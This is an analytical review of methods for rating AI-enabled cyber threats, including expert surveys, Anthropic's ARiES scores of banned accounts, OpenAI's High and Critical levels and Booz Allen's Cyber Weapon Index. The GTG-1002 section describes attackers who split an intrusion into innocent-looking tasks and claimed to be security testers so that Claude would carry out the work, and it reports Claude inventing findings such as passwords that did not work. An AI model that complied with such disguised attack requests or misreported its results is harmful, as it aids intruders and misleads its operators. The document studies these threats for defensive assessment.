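Q-sorting requires raters to fit their ratings to a fixed distribution. This keeps them from calling every attack severe and lets them spend their time on the extremes instead of on fine distinctions in the middle.

The drawback is that the scores on a full grid always add up to zero, however dangerous the delegates think the crimes are overall. If AI made every crime on the grid ten times easier, the order would be the same and each note would stay in its square. If most crimes became ten times easier and one became only five times easier, that one would probably move left and look like a shrinking threat. Standardisation also removes the overall level, because it sets the mean of each dimension to zero again. A repeat of the workshop in 2026 could show that network attacks had overtaken driverless cars, but not that AI-enabled crime as a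 whole had become more dangerous.

A crime's position also depends on which other crimes are on the grid. The paper reports ratings for 18 crimes (though it describes 20), and a grid has 16 squares, so no single grid can have held them all. Two crimes with the same average may therefore have been ranked against different sets of crimes. The number of groups the averages cover is also unclear. The paper's text gives six and the caption of its main chart gives five, but 31 people can't form five groups of at most six.

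The NCSC's table has no such constraint. Its analysts could have put "significant uplift" in every cell, so a later edition could have shown a general rise.

### The survey of AI and security experts

*The Threat of Offensive AI to Organizations* (Mirsky, Demontis and colleagues, 2023) covers attacks on organisations rather than crime in general. The researchers first reviewed 225 scientific papers and listed 32 things that AI could do for an attacker, such as guessing passwords, cloning a colleague's voice or choosing the next machine to attack. They then mapped each capability to the ATT&CK stages it would help with, and found at least one capability for all 14 stages.

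They then surveyed 35 people with at least two years' experience in both AI and security. Sixteen worked in universities and 19 in industry or government, at organisations including Microsoft, Google, Airbus and MITRE. The questionnaire had 204 questions and took 30 to 60 minutes, an average of at most about 18 seconds per question.

For each capability the experts gave four ratings from 1 to 7. Mirsky and colleagues adapted the four dimensions from the London workshop, but two of them changed meaning. Profit (P) became the attacker's benefit from using AI compared with other methods, which is close to uplift. Defeatability (D) changed direction, so that a high score now means that the attack is easy to stop. Achievability (A) is how easily the attacker can build, train and deploy the AI, and harm (H) is the damage. After rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1, Mirsky and colleagues calculated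 a threat score:

T = H × ½(P + A) / D

The average of profit and achievability represents the attacker's motivation. Dividing it by defeatability gives the "risk", and multiplying that by harm gives the threat, T. A threat counts as "significant" if T is above 1.

As an invented example, experts might rate a capability 6 for profit, 6 for achievability, 3 for defeatability and 5 for harm. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 6 turns these ratings into 0.83, 0.83, 0.33 and 0.67, so T = 0.67 × 0.83 / 0.33, or about 1.67. If the experts rate harm one point higher, T rises by a quarter. If they rate defeatability one point lower, T doubles. T is undefined for an attack that nobody could stop, because a defeatability rating of 1 becomes 0 and the formula divides by it.

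The label "significant" comes from the formula, not from a direct judgment by the experts, and it depends on how the researchers rescaled the ratings. A capability with average ratings of 3, 3, 2 and 4.5 scores 1.17 by the method above. If the researchers had divided each rating by 7 instead, it would score 0.96 and no longer count as significant.

By this measure, 19 of the 32 capabilities were significant. In the preprint, Mirsky, Demontis and colleagues (2021) had surveyed only 22 experts about a slightly different list, and reported 24 significant capabilities out of 33 in their summary but 23 in their results. The share fell from around 70% to 59%, but the panel had also changed, so the fall isn't evidence that the threats had shrunk. The preprint also gave a margin of error of about 20%, which is right for a percentage estimated from a random sample of 22, but the experts weren't a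 random sample. The researchers dropped the figure from the journal version.

### Academia and industry

The journal version ranks the ten most threatening capabilities separately for each half of the panel:

| Rank | Industry and government | Academia |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Impersonation | Impersonation |
| 2 | Spearphishing | Biometric spoofing |
| 3 | Phishing campaigns | Target selection |
| 4 | Building fake personas | Spearphishing |
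| 5 | Finding software flaws | Mining public information |
| 6 | Reverse engineering | Finding software flaws |
| 7 | Evading intrusion detection | Spying |
| 8 | Mining public information | Building fake personas |
| 9 | Password guessing | Phishing campaigns |
| 10 | Adapting attacks to the target | Stealing AI models |

The lists share six entries, four of which are forms of deception. The largest disagreement is over biometric spoofing, for example using AI to generate a fingerprint that unlocks a phone. Mirsky and colleagues suggest that academics ranked it second because they know the research on fooling face and fingerprint recognition, while people in industry know that few organisations rely on biometrics. People in industry were more worried about reverse engineering, which means working out how a finished program functions.

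Academics also gave higher scores in general. When Mirsky and colleagues sorted the capabilities into seven categories, all seven were significant based on the academics' scores, but industry's scores excluded stealth, credential theft and campaign resilience (keeping an attack's tools and footholds working for longer). The researchers attribute this to academics thinking about the future and industry about the present. Academics may also just use the upper end of a seven-point scale more freely, which Q-sorting would have hidden.

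The rankings changed considerably between the 2021 preprint and the later journal version. In the preprint, the industry half of the panel ranked reverse engineering first and the theft of AI models third. In the journal version, reverse engineering was sixth and model theft was no longer in the top ten. The journal text still lists model theft among the top three threats overall, which can hardly be right, because six other capabilities rank above it in both columns of the table. The same sentence appears in the preprint, where it fits the rankings, so it was probably carried over. Only impersonation and spearphishing can safely be called top threats in both versions.

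### Ratings by stage

Mirsky and colleagues also asked the experts to rate two statements about each ATT&CK stage on a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). The first was that attackers gain more from AI than from conventional methods at that stage, and the second was that AI helps attackers there more than it helps defenders. The first statement concerns uplift, though it doesn't specify which attacker.

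The experts saw the largest benefit in reconnaissance, resource development and initial access, the first three stages. They thought defenders had the advantage in using AI to detect execution, persistence and privilege escalation. Individual answers varied widely, with standard deviations of roughly 1.2 to 1.8 points. Capabilities that help with lateral movement ranked near the bottom.

The NCSC's table has much the same pattern but rests on different reasoning, so the two sources don't clearly corroborate each other. The NCSC based its high ratings on chatbots' writing, whereas Mirsky and colleagues thought that attackers could safely build and test their AI in the early stages, before entering the victim's network. Their manuscript is dated 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT.

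### The conclusions about autonomous attacks

Mirsky and colleagues concluded from the literature and the survey that AI was too immature to carry out attacks "without human supervision and aid". They thought it unlikely that botnets (networks of hijacked computers) would soon navigate something as complex as an organisation's network on their own. This forecast was the researchers' own, since the survey asked the experts how useful AI was at each stage, not when it would work alone.

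The forecast was based on how people built AI at the time. An attacker needed a separate model for each task and had to train it on suitable data. Data about the inside of a victim's network is hard to get from outside, so an attacker couldn't prepare a model for the later stages of an attack. Running a large model inside the network would also use enough computing power to reveal the intruder.

Language models removed most of these obstacles. They come already trained, and they can run on a remote server and send ordinary commands to the victim's machines. They also need less knowledge of the victim than Mirsky and colleagues assumed. Happe and Cito (2025), in *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing*, point out that over 90% of the world's thousand largest companies use Microsoft's Active Directory to manage user accounts and access rights. Much of what a model has learned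 about one company's network therefore applies to the next.

In July 2023, Happe and colleagues published a prototype that used a language model to gain administrator rights on a single, deliberately weak Linux machine. In February 2024, DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* still found no evidence that language models could complete several stages of an attack without human help. A year later, another prototype by Happe's group attacked a whole Active Directory network, though its results varied from run to run. Happe and Cito conclude that academic prototypes could by then escalate privileges and move laterally, and that the forecasts about social engineering, exploits and information gathering had come true.

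By the end of 2025, real attackers had caught up with the prototypes. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) summarises an Anthropic investigation which found that AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical operations in the espionage campaign GTG-1002. People did the rest, so the campaign doesn't quite refute the claim that attacks need human supervision. The complete takeovers of AISI's simulated network in April 2026 refute that claim, at least for an undefended network.

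These events also make the achievability ratings obsolete, because the experts had to assume that attackers would build and train the AI themselves, which few now need to do. But correcting that rating might not change the ranking much. Suppose the panel had rated choosing the next machine to attack at 5 for profit, 2 for achievability, 5 for defeatability and 5 for harm. Raising achievability to 6 would lift the threat score from 0.42 to 0.75, which is still below the threshold, because the attack remains easy to stop. So the low rating for lateral movement now depends mainly on whether defenders still catch intruders who use AI. Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra was barely better at evasion than its predecessor gives the panel some support on this point, even though the argument about autonomy has failed.

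### Wider and more recent studies

In *SoK: On the Offensive Potential of AI*, Schröer, Apruzzese and colleagues (2024) collected opinions from far more people. ("SoK" stands for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of review in computer security.) They surveyed 549 people with varied backgrounds and gathered the opinions of 12 experts. They also analysed 95 research papers and 38 briefings from security conferences such as Black Hat. They covered harm to people as well as to computer systems.

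These sources are hard to compare because a paper may demonstrate one attack in detail, while a member of the public may describe a vague fear in a sentence. Schröer and colleagues therefore drew up a common set of criteria about the technology involved and applied it to all four kinds of source. This lets them check whether an attack that worries the public also appears in research or at conferences. They report finding worrying uses of AI that earlier studies had overlooked.

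Differences between the laypeople and the experts still need careful interpretation. The laypeople only filled in a survey, whereas the experts first answered a separate survey and then wrote statements following set instructions, so part of any gap may come from the procedure. The groups also differ greatly in size, so one expert's change of mind shifts the experts' result by 8 percentage points, while one layperson's shifts the laypeople's result by 0.2. The study appeared in December 2024, before GTG-1002, so its results on autonomous attacks also reflect earlier beliefs.

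The recent studies closest to these panels ask experts for quantities instead of ranks. Rodriguez and colleagues asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each stage in historical attacks, which practitioners may know from experience. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) records experts' estimates of how much AI would help at individual ATT&CK stages, along with their reasons. On lateral movement, some experts argued that an AI able to automate hours of human work would help a great deal. Others doubted that it would improve on what skilled people can already do, and warned that its trial and error might set off alarms.

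## How do AI companies and contractors score misuse and models?

Few members of the expert panels could have seen the attacks they rated. An AI company has more direct evidence because it can look at what attackers asked its models to do. Anthropic used its records to score 832 accounts it had banned. OpenAI and the contractor Booz Allen rate models instead of attackers. OpenAI assigns a model a level that determines which safeguards it needs, and Booz Allen ranks models by how well they find software flaws and take over a test network.

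### Anthropic's AI Risk Enablement Score

Guru and colleagues introduced the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES) in June 2026, in their study of the banned accounts. An account's score runs from 0 to 100 and is the sum of three parts:

| Part | Points | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear malicious intent, technical sophistication, signals from threat intelligence, attempts to avoid detection |
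| Vulnerability | 0–35 | The model's capacity to enable the requested harm, a riskier interface |
| Impact | 0–30 | Scores from Anthropic's safety classifiers, investigators' view of the actual or potential consequences |

"Vulnerability" here covers what the model can contribute, not its usual meaning of a weakness in the victim's system. Among interfaces, Claude Code and the API, which lets other software use the model directly, earn the most points because they let an attacker automate more than a chat window does.

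Suppose the group attacking the pump maker had Claude Code write its malicious program. With invented points, the case might score 18 for threat (clear intent, modest skill), 27 for vulnerability and 7 for impact, because nobody has found a victim, for a total of 52. If investigators then learn that the group stole the drawings, impact might rise to 22 and the total to 67. The extra 15 points reflect only what the investigators know, since the group's actions and the help it got are the same in both cases.

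The total places the account in a low, medium, high or critical tier. Guru and colleagues give the maximum score for each part but not how the points are divided within it, so readers can't tell how many of the 35 threat points depend on technical sophistication. Their text doesn't give the boundaries between the tiers either.

Claude grades technical sophistication from the account's prompts and use of tools. The grade depends on the expertise the work required, the operator's skill and whether the tools were custom-made. Automated classifiers and human investigators score impact. An outsider would need the account's prompts and the investigators' notes to re-score it, but Anthropic has published anonymised results rather than this material.

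Guru and colleagues describe the score both as a measure of how concerning a case is and as a way to assess how much AI helped attackers plan their attacks. The first description fits the formula better. It also fits their decision to add the parts instead of multiplying them, which keeps one part that is close to zero from pulling the whole score down with it. The second description sounds like uplift, but the score has no baseline, and up to 35 of its points describe the attacker. A skilled criminal who got little from Claude could therefore score higher than a novice for whom Claude did everything.

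### The 832 accounts

Anthropic banned the accounts between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber activity. Its automated safeguards and threat intelligence team had found them. Guru and colleagues left out accounts with too little detail to classify. They summarised each remaining account's activity, extracted the techniques from the summary and matched them to version 18 of the catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations across all 14 stages.

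Accounts averaged 16.7 observations each, and the median account used 16 different techniques. Because these figures are so close, an observation probably records that an account used a technique at least once, not each time it did. If so, someone who asked for one phishing email and someone who asked for a thousand each add one observation, and the counts measure how many attackers wanted a kind of help but not how much of it they got.

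The need for detail also affects who is in the sample. Attackers who explain their plans to Claude at length give Anthropic plenty to classify. Those who split their work into innocent-looking requests give it less, and those who run an open-weight model on their own computers give it nothing. The accounts are therefore good evidence of how the people Anthropic caught used Claude, but much weaker evidence about AI-assisted attackers in general.

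Of the 832 accounts, 560 used Claude to develop malware. The telecoms company Verizon used 11 of the 12 months of data in its annual data breach report, and TechTarget reports that less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques.

### Why lateral movement goes with high scores

The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall, and the gap is probably not due to chance. If scores had a standard deviation of 15 (a figure assumed for illustration), the standard error for an average of 54 accounts would be about 2 points, much smaller than the gap of nearly 10. However, the scoring formula may have guaranteed that these accounts would score higher.

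Lateral movement can earn points in at least two parts of the score. It takes expertise, which Claude counts towards technical sophistication, and it usually means the attacker is already inside somebody's network, so investigators have a victim to consider when they judge impact. It may also earn points directly, because Guru and colleagues score individual techniques as well as accounts, and they list lateral movement among the activities with "the highest per-actor risk weight in our scoring". If the formula gives extra points for those techniques, the finding partly restates the formula. The phrase may instead mean only that accounts using them have high average scores, which wouldn't add to the circularity.

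Guru and colleagues did test for one kind of circularity. They removed technical sophistication from the score and ranked the accounts again. The top six stayed in the same order, and the Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.96. (Spearman's measure compares ranks, and a value of 1 means that the order is identical.)

This is less reassuring than it looks. Technical sophistication has a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score. Let s be the spread of the sophistication points divided by the spread of all the other points together. If the Spearman figure is close to an ordinary correlation, then

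(1 + 0.28s) / √(1 + s² + 0.56s) = 0.96

which gives s ≈ 0.33. The sophistication points vary only about a third as much as the rest, so removing them was never likely to change the order much. The test shows that Claude's opinion of an attacker's skill isn't what puts accounts at the top. It doesn't show whether impact or technique weights do. A better test would compare the 54 accounts with the others on the vulnerability part alone, since that part is supposed to capture the model's contribution.

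The link between attack stage and score is probably a real pattern in these accounts and partly a result of how the score is built. An attacker who wants help moving between machines has usually already broken in, which would worry a security team even without a score. Guru and colleagues publish the average score of accounts active at each stage. They don't assign points to stages, so readers can see which stages go with high scores but not how much any stage contributes to them.

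Accounts that used only the chat window, only the API or only agentic coding tools had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles, even though the formula gives more points for the last two. Either the interface is worth very few points, or chat-only accounts score more points on other factors. The number of techniques an account used also correlated only weakly with its risk score (0.27). Anthropic reports in its summary of the study, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), that the least skilled users tried about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

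### The rise from 33.5% to 56.1%

The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months of the study to 56.1% in the second six months. Guru and colleagues describe this as a 1.7-fold increase, which is correct for the share of accounts but indicates little about how much the scores rose.

If the two halves contained similar numbers of accounts, about 45% of all accounts were medium or higher, so the boundary between low and medium is just above the median score. Scores often cluster near the middle, and a small general rise can then move many accounts from low to medium. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 (another invented figure), an average rise of 7 points out of 100 would produce the whole change.

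The mix of techniques changed much less than the tiers. Between the two halves, account discovery (finding out which user accounts exist inside a network) rose by 8.9% and automated exfiltration by 6.2%, while the development of malware and other capabilities fell by 12%. The median number of techniques was 16 in both halves. Lateral movement is too rare to explain the 22.6-percentage-point rise in the share of accounts rated medium or higher. Even if all 54 accounts that used it belonged to the second half, they would make up only about 13% of that half.

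Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. New detectors may catch more serious attackers, and investigators with better tools may find more evidence of intent or harm, so the same behaviour would score higher than it would have a year earlier. However, earlier detection would lower some scores, because Anthropic would ban some people before they got inside a network.

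Better models could also raise scores. The vulnerability part of the score depends on what the model can do, and Anthropic released stronger models during the year, including Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The same request could therefore score higher in February 2026 than in April 2025 because the AI could help more, even if the attackers had not changed.

The published figures aren't enough to determine how much each of these causes contributed to the rise. Anthropic could get closer by running its March 2025 detectors on the whole year's data and having investigators re-score accounts from both halves without knowing the dates. Until then, the most accurate wording is in Anthropic's summary, which calls the rise "consistent with" AI making attackers more threatening. The summary's first conclusion, that AI is making malicious actors more dangerous, goes further than the data. Guru and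 colleagues' claim that the number of attackers using AI is growing also goes too far, because they selected the accounts by how much detail was available.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for what a model can do, because there are no banned accounts to study before a model is released. A model has High cyber capability if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by automating entire attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or by automatically finding and exploiting "operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

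A model reaches Critical if, with tools but without human intervention, it can develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical ...". A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. A model also reaches Critical if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when the user supplies only a general goal.

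OpenAI chose the thresholds to address harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model rated High significantly increases existing routes to such harm, and one rated Critical may open a new route. The £1 million theft from the pump maker is far below this scale. The levels form an ordinal scale with only three positions, because OpenAI dropped the terms "low" and "medium" in 2025, saying they had played no part in its decisions.

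OpenAI's ratings have more concrete consequences than most, because a High model needs safeguards before release and a Critical one also needs them during development. To assign a level, OpenAI first runs automated tests with indicative thresholds set in advance. It tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, gives it the best tools available and treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability. A group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and can ask for deeper study by experts. The group's recommendation is a "holistic judgment", so passing or failing a test doesn't by itself determine the level, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

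Phrases such as "reasonably hardened" and "operationally relevant" leave room for that judgement, and OpenAI hasn't always explained High in the same way. In a later post on cyber resilience, OpenAI described High as the ability to develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems, or to "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. The first criterion is close to the framework's definition of Critical, but the second is easier to meet than the framework's High because the model only has to assist with an intrusion, not automate it. One critic, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, was moderately worried about the thresholds, "especially for cyber".

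### The designations of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI had studied past incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to do damage at scale or avoid discovery. OpenAI tested the first skill with professional-level capture-the-flag challenges and the second with its Cyber Range, a set of emulated networks. It tested consistency with CVE-Bench, a public set of real flaws in web applications.

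GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three thresholds, but its lead over GPT-5.2-Codex was small. OpenAI had called the earlier model "very capable" in cybersecurity and placed it below High. The two models did equally well on the capture-the-flag challenges, and on CVE-Bench GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex 87%. OpenAI ran 34 of the CVE-Bench challenges three times each, or 102 attempts per model, so the gap is about three attempts. Even if all the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.5 percentage points, so a 3-point gap could easily be due to chance.

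OpenAI explained that GPT-5.2-Codex had lacked the consistency required for High, and the company tests consistency with CVE-Bench. Unless the Cyber Range also separated the two models, the level may have depended on a handful of attempts. A threshold always separates some models that are nearly the same, so readers may mistake a change of level for a large jump in ability.

OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model was High, but treated it as High because it couldn't rule this out. It also called success on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient". Capture-the-flag challenges follow scripted paths, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the Cyber Range has no active defences and lacks the clutter of a network in everyday use.

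OpenAI was also unsure at first about GPT-6 Astra, this time about whether it reached the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability. By 1 September OpenAI had decided, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) states that the model meets the threshold. The September designation therefore means that OpenAI believes Astra is Critical, whereas the February designation meant only that it thought GPT-5.3-Codex might be High.

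The published evidence for Astra mostly covers finding and exploiting flaws. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of developing exploits for known vulnerabilities. OpenAI worried that some of these vulnerabilities might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public only between June and August 2026. The flaws were in V8, the component that runs web page code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra succeeded far more often on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser's protections and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

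These results are serious, but they don't exactly match the definition. The definition requires exploits in "many" critical systems, but OpenAI describes expert assessments of only one browser and one operating system. The definition also requires that no human intervene. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead uses the phrase "without a person guiding each step", which would allow a person to guide some of them. OpenAI may have stronger evidence that it can't safely publish, and the framework allows it to redact results for that reason, but outsiders then have to trust its judgement.

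Irregular's finding that Astra didn't succeed against fully hardened targets doesn't necessarily contradict the Critical rating. A model needs only one of two routes to reach Critical, and the finding mainly counts against the second, carrying out whole attacks on such targets. "Hardened" may also mean something different in each company's tests. Irregular still concluded that attackers could use Astra to pose a meaningful risk to real systems, because the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws.

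Outsiders can run CVE-Bench and compare the results, but they can't run the Cyber Range or the new V8 test, which OpenAI built for its own use. The levels also don't show which attack stage a model is good at. High is supposed to mean that a bottleneck is gone, but defenders can't tell from the level which one. The tests suggest that for both models the bottleneck has more to do with exploits than with phishing or exfiltration.

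### Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index

Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) gives each model a number instead of a level. The index is the average of two scores:

CWI = (VRS + KCAS) / 2

The Vulnerability Research Score (VRS) measures how well a model finds flaws in finished programs without seeing their source code. The Kill Chain Attainment Score (KCAS) measures how far a model gets on its own in an intrusion that runs from initial access to full administrative control of a network. Booz Allen tests this with and without login credentials. The model controls a real attacking machine, without a menu of tools, and repeats each test. Booz Allen checks the results against network traffic, security logs and other records, because the model's own report of success may be false.

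Booz Allen launched the index in September 2026 and expanded it from 18 models to 30 on 28 October. Claude Opus 5 came first. It gained full control of the network in every attempt in both scenarios. The best Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, was seventh. It scored 70 for the intrusion, compared with 47 for the previous best Chinese model and 86 for the best American model.

If Claude Opus 5 always reached the end of the attack, and the KCAS measures how far a model gets, the model should have scored 100 rather than 86. The KCAS must also depend on something else, perhaps the time a model took or the number of mistakes it made, but Booz Allen doesn't mention it when explaining the score. Outsiders can check the averaging but can't work out how Booz Allen scored each intrusion.

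Averaging also hides differences that matter to a defender. A model that scores 30 for finding flaws and 86 for the intrusion averages 58, as does a model that scores 58 for both. The first is more dangerous to a company whose staff reuse passwords, because an intruder who can log in doesn't need a new flaw. A software maker might worry more about the second, which is better at finding flaws.

Refusals make the ranking even harder to interpret. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused to carry out attacks, and Booz Allen didn't have the special authorisation from their developers that might have changed this. Both models would still help to find flaws. If the index counts a refusal as zero for the intrusion, a model that scores 80 for finding flaws ends up at 40, the same as a cooperative model that scores 40 on both. The score would then depend on a model's skill, its safeguards and whether Booz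 Allen had its developer's authorisation. The ranking would misrepresent how useful the models are to an attacker who can get round the refusals. GLM-5.3-Flash doesn't raise this problem, because people can run it on their own computers, beyond its developer's control.

Of the three schemes, the index gives the most direct information about stages. Besides the scores, Booz Allen reports what each model achieved across seven stages: reconnaissance, initial access, foothold, credential access, privilege escalation, lateral movement and objective. This shows where an attack stopped, but not how good the model is at each stage. A model that fails to obtain any passwords may be excellent at lateral movement but never reach that stage. Testing the stages separately, as Irregular does with its single tasks, avoids this problem.

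## What do these ratings leave out?

A defender can use ratings by stage to learn where attackers use AI and decide where to look first. Guru and colleagues found that 84.4% of the banned accounts used Claude for some form of defense evasion, and 64.7% used it specifically to disguise files or code. Only 6.5% used it for lateral movement. Given these figures, a company has reason to expect more malware that is new to its antivirus software. It also has reason to watch for rarer signs of a serious intruder, such as copying passwords from a machine's memory, logging in remotely to other machines and planting web shells (hidden pages through which an intruder controls a server). Each of these was three to five times more common among the highest-risk accounts than overall.

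Rating an attack stage by stage works less well when an AI agent carries out most of the stages and decides when to move from one to the next.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to spy on technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributed the campaign to the Chinese state and labelled the group GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports about 30 targets and a handful of successful intrusions.

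The group's operators gave their software a target, and it split the attack into small tasks, such as scanning a server or testing a password. It gave each task to Claude without the wider context, so that each looked legitimate by itself. The operators also claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. The software tracked progress and used the results of each task to write the next request. People stepped in mainly to approve the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen passwords for lateral movement, and the choice of data to take.

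Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work and people contributed 10–20% of the total effort. In one of its examples, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing it. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes. People account for somewhere between 1% and 14% of the time in these examples, but they would account for a much larger share of the decisions, since they chose the targets and approved each escalation.

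Outsiders soon questioned the account. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) covered doubts about the headline figure. The security researcher Daniel Card called the claim "marketing guff", according to a BleepingComputer article archived by the AI Incident Database. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant who summed up the report as "90% Flex 10% Value". Much of the scepticism arose because Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as server addresses or malware fingerprints that other organisations could look for in their own records. BleepingComputer asked for technical information and got no answer.

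The complaint about indicators is fair, because without them nobody outside Anthropic can check how much the AI did. MITRE's entry for the campaign appears to follow Anthropic's account, so it isn't independent confirmation. However, Anthropic included details that wouldn't help it advertise Claude. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

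Later events make the general claim more believable. On 30 November 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned about agentic offensive frameworks, programs that use language models to automate stages of an attack. CISA had responded to numerous incidents involving them, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. These incidents show that such attacks happen, but they don't confirm the 80–90% figure for GTG-1002.

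### Orchestration across stages

Guru and colleagues mapped GTG-1002 to 30 techniques across 13 of the 14 stages. This is more than the median account's 16 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts had comparable profiles and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The count also depends on who does the mapping. MITRE lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques for the same campaign. Its list omits two lateral movement techniques (ways of moving between machines) that Guru and colleagues include, even though its summary mentions lateral movement.

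The campaign got the maximum of 100 on Anthropic's risk score, which adds up points for the attacker, the model's contribution and the impact. Guru and colleagues attribute this to the group's use of an AI agent to link the stages. That can't be inferred from the score, because up to 65 of the points are for the attacker and the impact. A state-sponsored group that broke into government agencies would earn many of those points even if it did everything by hand.

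Still, an invented example shows why linking the stages matters. Suppose the group attacking the pump maker uses a model for 13 stages that take an hour each. If a person has to read each result and start the next stage, and does so an average of eight hours after the previous stage ends, the attack takes 13 + (12 × 8) = 109 hours. An agent that starts each stage itself finishes in 13 hours. The model does the same work at every stage in both cases, so the stage ratings are identical, but the second attack is about eight times faster.

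Guru and colleagues want MITRE to add ATT&CK categories that apply across the stages of an attack and cover autonomous behaviour, such as an agent choosing its next move. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that ATT&CK had no ID for this kind of orchestration and that it was discussing changes with MITRE. ATT&CK's October release includes new AI-related techniques, and MITRE also added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure to its list of campaigns. MITRE's entry for GTG-1002 includes techniques for obtaining access to an AI model and using it to generate documents, but neither describes an agent deciding what to do next.

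A new category would at least give analysts a common name for the behaviour. But a simple yes or no would soon stop separating dangerous attackers from the rest. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that GTG-1002's way of working has spread to every class of attacker it investigated, and that anyone can download a framework such as PentAGI that does much the same. It would be more informative to record how far an agent gets between human decisions. That describes the whole attack, so it needs a rating of its own beside the table. (Orchestration also makes the stages depend on one another, which matters to anyone who wants to combine their ratings.)

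It would be useful to record the order and timing of an attacker's actions for the same reason. A director at the data company Cribl argues in TechRadar's *The most dangerous attacker of the past year looked completely ordinary* that almost any single technique could be innocent. Administrators also list user accounts and log in to machines remotely. It looks much more like an attack when somebody lists the accounts, collects passwords, moves to another machine and gathers files there in quick succession than when the same actions are spread over several days.

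### Speed and number of attacks

CISA said that agentic frameworks make attacks faster and let attackers go after more organisations and try more ways in, but don't change attackers' techniques or the flaws they target. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google's analysts came to a similar conclusion in November 2026. If they are right, an attack by one of these frameworks can look the same in ATT&CK as one that people carried out by hand years ago.

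Anthropic's September 2026 report gives examples from suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it. One affiliate used a single stolen developer token (a digital key to a company's systems) to take full control of the victim's cloud environment in about three hours. Another operation collected over 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. The label "credential access" would correctly describe the second case, but it would also describe the theft of one password.

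Stage ratings can fall when the overall threat rises. Google found that attackers using these frameworks currently give up stealth for speed and leave many traces. An analyst who rates only how well they evade detection would score them lower, although they may do more damage overall. For example, a gang that attacks 10 companies a month by hand and succeeds 5% of the time would average one victim every two months. If it used an agent to attack 300 companies a month and succeeded 2% of the time, it would average six victims a month, 12 times as many, even though each attack was less likely to succeed.

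An extra column could show speed, as the hours an attacker needs for each stage with and without AI. The number of attacks applies to the whole campaign, so it wouldn't fit in a column of values for each stage. An analyst could list it on a separate line, as attempts per month, but would also need success rates to draw any conclusions about harm.

### What attackers could already do with ordinary tools

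GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, that professional security testers also use. The software the group built itself mostly connected those tools to Claude. MITRE's entry records that the group used Claude Code to scan the targets' internet addresses, so a table of AI use would mark reconnaissance. Scanners did that job long before language models existed, so the uplift at that stage may have been close to zero.

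The ratings leave out the baseline, which is what the attackers could have done without AI. Anthropic describes the group as well resourced, so it could presumably have hired more people, in which case the AI mostly saved labour. Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, with two to ten minutes of human attention. If an expert would have needed as long as Claude did, the AI cut human time by a factor of between 6 and 120. The true saving was probably smaller, because scanners and password crackers run unattended anyway, so some of Claude's hours replaced machine time rather than a person's time.

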